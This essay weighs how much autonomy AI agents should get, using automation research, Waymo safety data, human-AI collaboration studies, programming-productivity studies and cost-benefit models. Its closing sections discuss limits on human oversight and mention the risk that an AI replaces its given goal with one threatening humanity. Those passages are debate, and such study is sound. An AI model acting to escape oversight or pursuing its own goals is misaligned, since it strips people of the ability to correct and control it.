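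These incidents are good evidence that people can stop a machine's mistake when they have a separate source of information, some time and the authority to act. The manager who approves an email agent's messages often lacks the separate source. If the agent misreads a contractor's date and shows the manager only its own summary, the summary and the proposed reply will match. To see that both are wrong, the manager would have to open the contractor's original email, as the duty officers looked at the sensors.

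### Less practice and harder work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that the operator's contribution matters more as the system becomes more advanced. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her as saying that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

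In a passage quoted by Inner Airmanship (2018), a site about flying, Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". But operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal work. Human Factors 101 adds that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it.

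Suppose the office manager used to answer 50 emails a day and now lets the agent answer them. A year later, the agent gets stuck in a dispute over a tenant's deposit and hands the manager a thread of 40 messages. The manager has to work out what the agent has promised, find the relevant rule and calm an angry tenant, after a year without handling even a simple complaint. A manager who had handled the dispute from the start would already know the facts.

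Mistakes also become harder to spot as they become rarer. If the agent sends 100 emails a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, a manager who reads every one with perfect attention will find a mistake about once every ten working days. The company could preserve the manager's skill by keeping some emails for the manager to answer, but it would then lose some of the time it hoped to save.

Bainbridge's argument partly supports Mitchell and colleagues, because it implies that a failure can do more damage after people have handed over most of the work. But it also counts against their preference for semi-autonomous agents, because the agent's success may gradually make the person in charge of it worse at the job.

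### The lumberjack effect and the dispute over it

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which some of them combined 18 experiments that tested this trade-off. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it went beyond collecting and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

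The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the degree of automation matched each result. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, −1 that they are exactly opposite, and 0 that they have no consistent relationship:

| Result | Average correlation with the degree of automation | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
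| Performance when people took over after a failure | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of what was happening | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but with poorer awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The correlations use only the order of the results, so they can't show how much better or worse people performed. The relationships with workload and awareness were less consistent than the benefit to routine performance.

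The trade-off looked sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation was associated with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.68) and worse performance when people had to take over (−0.90), though apparently only two of the six measured taking over. On the Hugging Face scale, the equivalent step comes near the bottom, between a simple processor that summarises an email and a router that determines what happens to it. If the finding applies to agents, people could lose much of their ability to take over long before an agent writes its own code.

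More automation can reduce total harm even if people handle breakdowns worse. Suppose it cuts routine mistakes from 30 in every 1,000 jobs to 10, and each mistake costs $50. The company saves $1,000 per 1,000 jobs. But when the system breaks down, a manager who is out of practice loses $5,000, while a well-practised one would have lost only $500. The extra automation then reduces total harm only if breakdowns happen less than once in every 4,500 jobs.

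The experiments may not represent skilled work well. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Those four gave little support for a general trade-off. One, with air traffic controllers, found no relationship between automation and any of the results in the table. Another, with airline pilots, found better routine performance at higher automation but didn't test how well pilots took over. Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, found that awareness improved as automation increased.

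They also doubted that a single scale of automation was useful for designing complex systems. They cited a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had set rigid levels of cockpit automation and later abandoned them. Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't fit a single order from less to more automated. The Hugging Face scale has a similar difficulty with agents that combine different tools, permissions and approval rules.

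In 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning had published the nuclear study in full, Wickens and colleagues replied that it wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the system that guided operators through their procedures kept working. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that wouldn't close. Good guidance could help operators deal with a stuck valve without preparing them for times when the guidance itself was wrong.

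They had four other criticisms:

- The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, more than whether they knew the current readings.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch.
- The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare normal conditions with failures.

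Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators, and regard the question as open for complex workplaces. That is fair, because the experiments give good reason to expect the trade-off when people with a few hours of training monitor an unfamiliar system, but are weaker evidence about an accountant who has done the job for 20 years and reviews an agent's invoices.

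### When a person and an AI system decide together

A reviewer can affect the result even when nothing has broken down. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

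Suppose an AI system makes the right decision in 90 of 100 cases and a person would do so in 80. The person reviews the system's decisions and overrules 15 of them, correcting five mistakes but spoiling ten good decisions. Together they get 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. To improve on the system, the person has to know when it is likely to be wrong, and a more accurate person would be better at that.

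Those experiments predate most current agents, and many involved a single judgement, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, rather than a long series of actions. More recent tests of people overseeing agents are not much more encouraging. In Anthropic's test, people refused far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check blocked. If people also refused 13.6% of the commands the check missed, adding human review would raise the share stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%. The gain would be even smaller if the commands the check missed were also the hardest for people to recognise.

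People may review actions better when they have fewer to review, as they did in the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Giving an agent more autonomy over ordinary messages could therefore make human review of the risky ones more effective.

### Partial, conditional and driverless cars

Cars are the best-documented case of machines taking over a dangerous job from ordinary people. The engineering organisation SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from none to a car that can drive itself anywhere. Three of the levels between those extremes differ mainly in what the person has to do:

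| Kind of automation | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Partial (level 2) | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the car |
| Conditional (level 3) | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but has to take over when the car asks |
| Driverless (level 4) | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |

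Partial automation gives the driver the job that Bainbridge warned about. The driver has little to do for long periods but may have to react within a second. Under conditional automation, the driver no longer has to watch constantly, but a driver who has been reading must understand the traffic before taking over safely.

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, and its sister institute reported on crashes and insurance claims involving partly automated Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Other research by the institute has found that automatic emergency braking, which acts when a driver fails to brake in time, prevents many rear-end crashes. With this feature, a person does all the ordinary driving under the machine's supervision. Jamieson and Skraaning note that SAE's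 levels leave out emergency braking.

Driverless cars have a much better record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag or a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more frequent.

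In June 2026, Waymo (2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles, up to the end of March. Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries.

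That last percentage corresponds to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small could be low by chance, and the expected number could be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

These results are strong evidence that handing over control does not always make people less safe. A Waymo passenger controls far less than a driver does but is much less likely to be in a crash that seriously injures someone, and people outside the car are safer too.

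### The limits of the comparison

Waymo has a clear interest in the result, and it supplies the mileage and chose the method. But the crash reports come from a mandatory federal system, Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat the calculations, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. These arrangements make a large hidden error less likely.

Some uncertainty comes from the figures for human drivers. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figures on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes with its cars would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for serious-injury crashes. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers normally omit them. Any crash caused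 by another driver swerving around a Waymo car would be missing unless the Waymo car was also hit.

The comparison also covers only surface streets, which leaves out motorways, and the cities where Waymo operates get little snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in older cars with fewer safety features, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be safer than this benchmark. Waymo accounts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

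Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under a safety driver's supervision, and this is the most important limit of the comparison. Suppose office employees get 4 of every 100 emails wrong, an unattended agent gets 2 wrong, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the agent's mistakes reduces that to 0.8. Replacing the employees with the unattended agent would halve the mistakes, but removing the reviewer from a supervised agent would multiply them by two and a half. Whether an increase in autonomy looks safe or dangerous can therefore depend on the starting point.

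Judging by Waymo's numbers, even a perfect safety driver would have prevented only about three serious crashes in 271 million miles. One who caused more than three, perhaps by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, would have done more harm than good. Three crashes over that distance is about one every 90 million miles, while average human drivers are involved in a serious crash about every 5 million miles. Safety drivers intervene only occasionally, so their rate could be much lower than that of people who drive all the time. But as the car becomes safer, a supervisor has to make fewer mistakes to reduce the overall risk.

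### Whether the middle levels are the riskiest

The driving evidence might suggest that risk rises when people and machines share control, then falls when the machine takes over completely, since partial automation brings no clear safety benefit and driverless cars bring a large one. Bainbridge's argument could explain this, because a driver has to supervise a partly automated car but may be poorly prepared to do so, whereas a driverless car doesn't depend on anyone being ready to supervise it.

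But the insurers' research shows only that the safety benefits of partial automation are hard to find, not that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The insurers studied privately owned cars from other manufacturers, while Waymo studied a professionally maintained fleet with more sensors and chosen routes. The gap between their results comes partly from Waymo's better technology and easier conditions. Neither comparison covers conditional automation, so they don't give a single risk curve across all the levels.

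The 2014 meta-analysis also found no level up to which automation could increase without drawbacks. Each increase seemed to improve routine performance but raise the risk when people had to take over. This casts doubt on the advice of some earlier researchers, who had recommended medium automation as the best compromise because it kept people involved while reducing their work. The meta-analysis did suggest that people who might need to take over later should keep some part in choosing actions.

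The most worrying arrangement is therefore a particular kind of partial autonomy, in which the system makes serious mistakes often enough to need a supervisor but so rarely that the supervisor stops paying attention. The supervisor also has too little time or information to correct the mistakes. An agent that asks a tired manager to approve 300 actions in a morning probably fits this description, but a semi-autonomous agent that prepares one important contract for a lawyer to study doesn't.

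### What carries over to software agents

Self-driving cars show that a machine can be much safer than the people it replaces, even when nobody supervises it from moment to moment. The same could be true of agents. If an email agent sends fewer files to the wrong people than employees do, letting it work alone could protect tenants' privacy. The company would need to count employees' mistakes as carefully as the agent's, because it may not have recorded them before it started using the agent.

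The size of Waymo's advantage doesn't carry over to AI agents. Waymo's cars do one job with a few controls and a clear measure of failure, crashes per mile. An agent may write a contract and change a database on the same day, and a mistake in either can stay hidden for months. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection. An agent's good record on one task is therefore weaker evidence about its next task than a car's good record on one street is about another street in the same city.

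People can be better at supervising agents than cars because they can have more time to step in. A driver may have a second to prevent a crash, but a manager can hold a price quote until the next day and check it against the original request. This advantage disappears when an agent takes hundreds of actions an hour or has to respond to an emergency. It also depends on the manager using the time, and experienced users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer individual actions and rely more on interrupting the agent.

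Waymo's record counts more against the claim that every increase in autonomy raises the risk to people than against the recommendation to avoid fully autonomous agents. On the Hugging Face scale, a driverless taxi is closest to a multi-step agent. It chooses one action after another without a person, but it works with the steering, brakes and accelerator that its designers gave it and doesn't write itself new tools. Its safety shows that people can give up control over thousands of decisions and be better off, but it isn't evidence that they would be better off with an agent that could change what it was able to do.

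## Whether benefits rise in step with risk

People often accept a risk because of what they get in return. Someone who drives to see a friend would be safer at home, but the visit is usually worth it. The same could be true of letting an agent work alone, so the case against fully autonomous agents depends on how much good they would do as well as how much harm.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, yet their appendix lists benefits at the top level for six of the fourteen values. It lists very similar ones at the level below:

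| Value | Benefit of a multi-step agent | Benefit of a fully autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistiveness | Manages whole workflows without intervention | Automates complex processes completely |
| Efficiency | Improves complex workflows | Automates as much as possible |
| Flexibility | Coordinates complex systems | Connects to any system |
| Humanlikeness | Behaves in complex, humanlike ways | Interacts very naturally |
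| Relevance | Understands context deeply | Understands context fully and adapts to it |
| Sustainability | Finds new climate solutions | May find breakthrough solutions |

### What "no clear benefit" can mean

The right-hand column mostly lists more of what a multi-step agent already provides. If that agent can manage a whole workflow without anyone stepping in, it is hard to see what complete automation would add. The paper also accepts that greater autonomy can bring real benefits in particular settings. Its claim makes most sense as one about the last step, that fully autonomous agents may be useful but people could get nearly all the same benefits without them.

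Whether the claim is true depends on which of the paper's two definitions of full autonomy applies. If any agent that writes and runs new code counts as fully autonomous, the claim is wrong, because many programmers now get far more code written by using such agents.

The claim is much more plausible if the code must also go beyond predefined constraints. If the office manager's agent needs to read spreadsheets, a developer can let it write programs on an isolated machine. The benefit comes from the new code, and isolating the machine has few drawbacks. If a useful job needs wider limits, the developer can usually widen them.

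The claim is weakest for solutions that nobody has foreseen. According to the paper, autonomy increases an agent's ability to find new approaches to environmental problems. A developer can't give permission in advance for something nobody has imagined. But an agent can find a solution without carrying it out. For example, it could use a simulation to design a better way to run a city's traffic lights, and leave the city to decide whether to use it. Letting the agent reprogram the lights itself would save only the time the city takes to decide.

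### Hopes for general AI

The paper answers several people who see a benefit in full autonomy. Some researchers have argued that building complete autonomous agents helps explain human intelligence. The paper also cites an interview with Alex Garland, the director of *Ex Machina*, for the idea that powerful AI could counterbalance human errors and irrationality. Researchers could build agents to study intelligence in a laboratory, with strict containment. Counterbalancing human errors requires people to give up some control, because an AI system can't correct a person's mistake if the person can always overrule it.

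The most ambitious hopes are for artificial general intelligence, which its supporters expect to help with climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains. According to some philosophical work, it would be fully autonomous. If both views are right, refusing to build fully autonomous AI means giving up those benefits. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people could build such a system and still keep some control over it.

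That reply is convincing where the benefit comes from capability. A system that designs a drought-resistant crop is useful even if people decide where to plant it. But the reply is less convincing where the benefit comes from the speed or amount of work, because having people check the work may limit how much gets done.

### What programmers have gained

Software development offers the best evidence on this limit, because programmers have used several generations of AI tools and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, a supervised agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent takes a whole task and returns the result.

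They measured output at several stages. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks other developers to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a version packaged for users. Each column below shows how much one kind of tool added, as a percentage of what developers produced before they adopted it:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
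| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Together, the three kinds of tool increased commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The effect of greater autonomy depends on which output is measured. Moving from supervised to autonomous agents added fewer commits than moving from autocomplete to supervised agents, but slightly more pull requests. The whole increase in releases came from autocomplete and supervised agents. The researchers didn't estimate the autonomous agents' effect on releases because those agents couldn't publish one, though some of their code may have ended up in versions that people published later.

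The gains were smaller still for people who use software. New applications became more common in three of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. Many of the extra applications may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them.

To estimate these effects, the researchers matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other was followed by a rise of about 23%, so busy periods alone probably don't explain the 109% rise with supervised agents. But the three generations of tools differ in capability as well as autonomy. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model. The same problem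 affects Anthropic's finding that its own staff succeeded more often on hard tasks while intervening less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The effect of AI itself was probably smaller, with pull requests increasing to about 1.5 times their previous level under the study's more cautious method. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

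This study tracks how much developers used AI, not how autonomous the AI was. But the share of the company's pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer of the changes. More code therefore entered the company's products without a person checking it, which is an increase in autonomy, but reversals didn't become more common.

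That is mild evidence that a company can drop some human review without an obvious loss of quality. However, automated review replaced some of the human review, and the models improved over the same months. He and colleagues also warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, particularly if fewer people read the code. The company also produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, so even a steady share of reversals would mean about three times as many changes that went wrong.

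### Agents working alone and with people

In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office tasks that involve many related files, 20 experts who could use agents as assistants did significantly better at every level of difficulty than agents working alone. The experts' scores didn't fall much on harder tasks. Agents have improved quickly since May 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that adds new studies as they appear, gives a less favourable picture of collaboration. In its latest run, which covers 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. This agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But that meta-analysis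 also found gains from collaboration when the task was to create something, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out.

The benefits also depend on how people and agents share the work. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which AI models played the human members of a team. Adding members to a team with no structure could make the results worse, but results improved when the team had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Reducing the agents' autonomy may therefore have made them more useful, although simulated people don't get tired or distracted as real reviewers do.

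Even when time is the main benefit, which is when full autonomy looks most attractive, a person can get most of the saving while still checking the agent's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. At that rate, an agent needs about seven minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. If checking the result takes the person 20 minutes, using the agent with a check saves 40 minutes of the person's time, and dropping the check saves only another 20.

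These studies differ in how well they isolate autonomy:

| Study | What it compares | Does the agent's autonomy vary? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The same developers before and after they used AI | Not by design, though human review declined |
| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of programming tools | Yes, but capability varies too |
| *Workspace-Bench 1.0* | Agents alone and experts who can use agents | Yes, but the experts may do much of the work |
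| *AutoAnalysis* | People, AI systems and combinations of the two | Yes, across many different kinds of study |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | Teams with and without approval rules and shared memory | Yes, but with simulated people |
| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Agents and people doing the same tasks | No, because it includes no supervised agents |

### Three ways benefits could grow

Each step in autonomy might add the same benefit, such as saving an office manager another hour a week. Each step might also add less than the one before. Having an agent sort the mail could save five hours a week, having it draft the replies could save three more, and letting it send them without approval could save only one more.

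The third possibility is that benefits jump when agents no longer need any human attention. Suppose a manager has 480 minutes a day to supervise agents. The manager can supervise 48 agents if each needs 10 minutes of attention, or 480 if each needs one minute. If they need none, the manager's time no longer limits the number. The company could also answer tenants at three in the morning, when even a few seconds of required approval would mean someone had to be awake.

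Demirer and colleagues describe the same contrast mathematically. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with new effort. Suppose AI makes the earlier output unlimited, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. That stage's output can then grow at most by a factor of

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ* ÷ (*σ* − 1))

Here *θ* is how strongly a stage's output responds to the output of the stage before, and *σ* is how easily that earlier output can replace people's effort. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1, meaning neither can easily replace the other. The researchers estimate *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25, so even free and unlimited code would multiply output at the next stage by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, a gain of 59%. The gain shrinks at each later stage, to about 9% for releases.

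If AI could do every stage without review, this limit would disappear and the gain would be "in principle infinite". The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they estimated its two numbers from autocomplete alone. People can also move their effort to wherever work piles up. Still, the model gives good reason to think the last bit of human involvement might hold back more output than all the earlier steps.

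This jump can come below the top of the Hugging Face scale, as it does with driverless taxis. An email agent with fixed tools could also work all night. It would need to write its own code only if it repeatedly got jobs its tools couldn't do, and it could still run that code within preset limits. The jump therefore comes from working unattended, which an agent can do within constraints.

### Where to stop

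Suppose people could measure benefits and risks in the same units, and the five levels scored as follows:

| Level | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Router | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Tool call | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Multi-step agent | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Fully autonomous agent | 27 | 30 | −3 |

Both benefit and risk rise at every level, but the tool call is the best choice. Moving up to a multi-step agent adds 6 to the benefit and 7 to the risk, so the extra autonomy isn't worth it. The claim that risk always rises is not enough to support the paper's recommendation, because risk also rises in the step from a simple processor to a router, which is well worth taking.

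Now suppose that removing people entirely makes the benefit jump, so that the fully autonomous agent has a benefit of 45 instead of 27. Its benefit minus risk is then 15, which makes it the best choice, although none of the risks has changed. A developer who considered only one step at a time would miss this gain and stop at the tool call, because the step to a multi-step agent still isn't worth taking by itself.

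Small differences in the estimates can also change the choice. With a benefit of 45, full autonomy is best only if its risk is below 34. At 35, the tool call is better. Researchers can't yet measure the risks of agents anywhere near that precisely.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

The table combines everyone's benefits and risks, but they often fall on different people. Suppose the rental company receives all the benefit and its tenants bear all the risk. With the original numbers, the company would gain 3 by moving from a multi-step agent to a fully autonomous one, and the tenants would lose 16. A company that considered only its own interests would make the change, and it would choose the highest level of autonomy whatever the risks to tenants, as long as each step brought it some benefit.

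If the last benefit were 45, the company would gain 21 from the same step. It could pay the tenants 16 to cover their loss and still be 5 better off. Without that payment, the total would be higher but the tenants would be worse off. Payment makes up for some harms better than others. A company can refund a rent payment that went to the wrong account, but it can't make a tenant's leaked medical history private again.

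Workers can also lose out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that replacing employees with agents could widen the divide between the people who build the technology and the people whose data it uses, often without their consent. Even workers who keep their jobs may fare worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, an increase in workload that the company's measure of success left out.

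These differences strengthen the case for outside limits on autonomy, but they don't alone justify a ban at one level. Making companies pay for the harm their agents cause would also give them a reason to stop increasing autonomy at the right level, if someone could trace the harm to the company and the company could afford to pay.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harms may be too serious to weigh against convenience or profit. Mitchell and colleagues describe the possible harm from a fully autonomous agent as unbounded, and their nuclear example is a mistake nobody could have reversed. If a harm were literally infinite, any chance of it would outweigh every finite benefit.

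Taken literally, that argument rules out too much. A router could contribute to a nuclear war if it sent a missile warning to the wrong command post. The chance may be tiny, but any chance of infinite harm means infinite expected harm. The calculation would therefore rule out both the router and the fully autonomous agent, and give no reason to prefer one to the other.

The argument is more useful when the harm is finite but permanent. Suppose an agent saves a company $20,000 a year and has one chance in 10,000 each year of causing a $50 million disaster. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, so the agent seems worth using. If 10,000 companies use similar agents and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in any given year is 63%. Together the companies save $200 million a year, four times the expected loss. That would be worthwhile if money could repair the damage, but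 it might not be if the disaster killed people.

One response is to set a limit on the chance of irreversible harm and compare benefits and risks only among systems below it. If the fully autonomous agent in the earlier table exceeded the limit, the tool call would be the best choice even if the agent's benefit were 45. But the limit would often exclude different systems from the ones the Hugging Face paper argues against. The isolated invoice agent could easily pass, while an agent with fixed tools that controls a power station might fail.

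Keeping people in control can also cause irreversible harm. If driverless cars prevent deaths, more people die with each year of delay. A rule based only on deaths caused by autonomous systems would leave out the deaths that happen because a safer system wasn't available.

Irreversibility is still a good reason to wait when waiting would bring better information. Suppose the benefit of full autonomy is 45 and its risk is equally likely to be 15 or 45. The average risk is 30, so going ahead now gives an average result of 15, compared with 11 for the tool call. A developer who learned the true risk first could choose full autonomy if the risk was 15 and keep the tool call if it was 45. Those results are 30 and 11, for an average of 20.5. When harm can be undone, people can learn the risk by trying the agent and withdrawing it if necessary, but when it can't, they need to learn from tests and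 less dangerous uses first.

### The cases for and against restraint

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue for this kind of delay. They think developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy. Their main reasons are that language models invent plausible falsehoods, that agents misread ambiguous instructions, and that the law doesn't make clear who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. They express the overall value of a system, *U*, as

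*U* = *V* × *S* − *C*ₕ − *C*ₑ

*V* is the value of a successful task, *S* is the share of tasks that succeed, *C*ₕ is the cost of human involvement and *C*ₑ is the cost of errors, including costs to society. The best amount of human involvement is the amount that makes *U* largest.

Suppose each correct action by the email agent is worth $5. The agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and each mistake costs $50, so 100 actions without a reviewer are worth 98 × $5 − $100, or $390. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the mistakes and adds none raises this to 99.2 × $5 − $40, or $456, so the company can pay the reviewer up to $66 per 100 actions without losing money. If a better model gets only 0.5% of its actions wrong, that limit falls to $16.50. But if each of that model's mistakes costs $5,000, the limit rises to about $1,500.

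Zou and colleagues use their formula to answer three objections to keeping people involved. They accept that review is slow, but suggest that agents could do most of a task alone and involve people only at critical decisions. They defend the cost of reviewers by pointing out that errors can cost much more. They also argue that even imperfect feedback can supply information that an agent lacks. This last reply is the weakest, because people often worsen the results of a system that is more accurate than they are by overruling it when it is right.

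They also expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves, and their formula allows it to fall to zero. Their argument could therefore eventually support full autonomy for some jobs, whereas Mitchell and colleagues say that people should always keep some control.

Adewumi and colleagues explicitly reject a time limit on human oversight. They argue that some of their reasons for it will always apply, including that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They add that systems trained on human data inherit human faults such as prejudice and deception, which have persisted for generations. They would keep oversight even where full automation was possible and profitable, partly because doing so would give workers time to learn new skills.

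The threat to humanity is the most serious of these reasons, and even a small chance of it could justify great caution. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues cite a sharp rise in reported AI incidents after early 2023, but AI use also grew quickly in that period. They define a fully autonomous system partly by its lack of responsible oversight, so the claim that oversight is needed is nearly true by definition. They also leave developers to decide what responsible oversight means in each case, so one company might require approval for every action while another only reads a monthly summary.

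The best argument against limiting an agent's autonomy applies when the agent is better at a job than the people who check it. A required reviewer might then add more mistakes than they catch, and would certainly slow the work down. If the work is finding treatments for a disease, patients who could have recovered will die while the results wait for approval. The results in *AutoAnalysis* and Waymo's safety record make it plausible that agents are already better than their reviewers at some jobs, or will be.

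Adewumi and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people are a bottleneck to progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value and their autonomy. Those are real losses, but a patient waiting for a treatment could reasonably think they matter less than getting it. Adewumi and colleagues also discuss the argument that earlier societies prospered by combining labour-saving machines with social insurance and collective bargaining, and they treat this combination as similar to human oversight. But a country could protect workers who lose their jobs without requiring anyone to approve what the machines do.

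So far, there is more evidence that human bottlenecks hold work back than that removing them might bring enormous gains. Autonomous programming agents produced many more pull requests, but nobody has shown a similar increase in software that people use. The arguments against restraint also support letting agents work unattended more strongly than letting them work without limits. An agent could search for treatments day and night on a contained system, using code it wrote itself, without being able to order chemicals or change patients' prescriptions. To show that the risk is worth taking, supporters of full autonomy in the Hugging Face paper's stricter sense would need to identify a valuable job that an agent could do only by going beyond the limits people had set.
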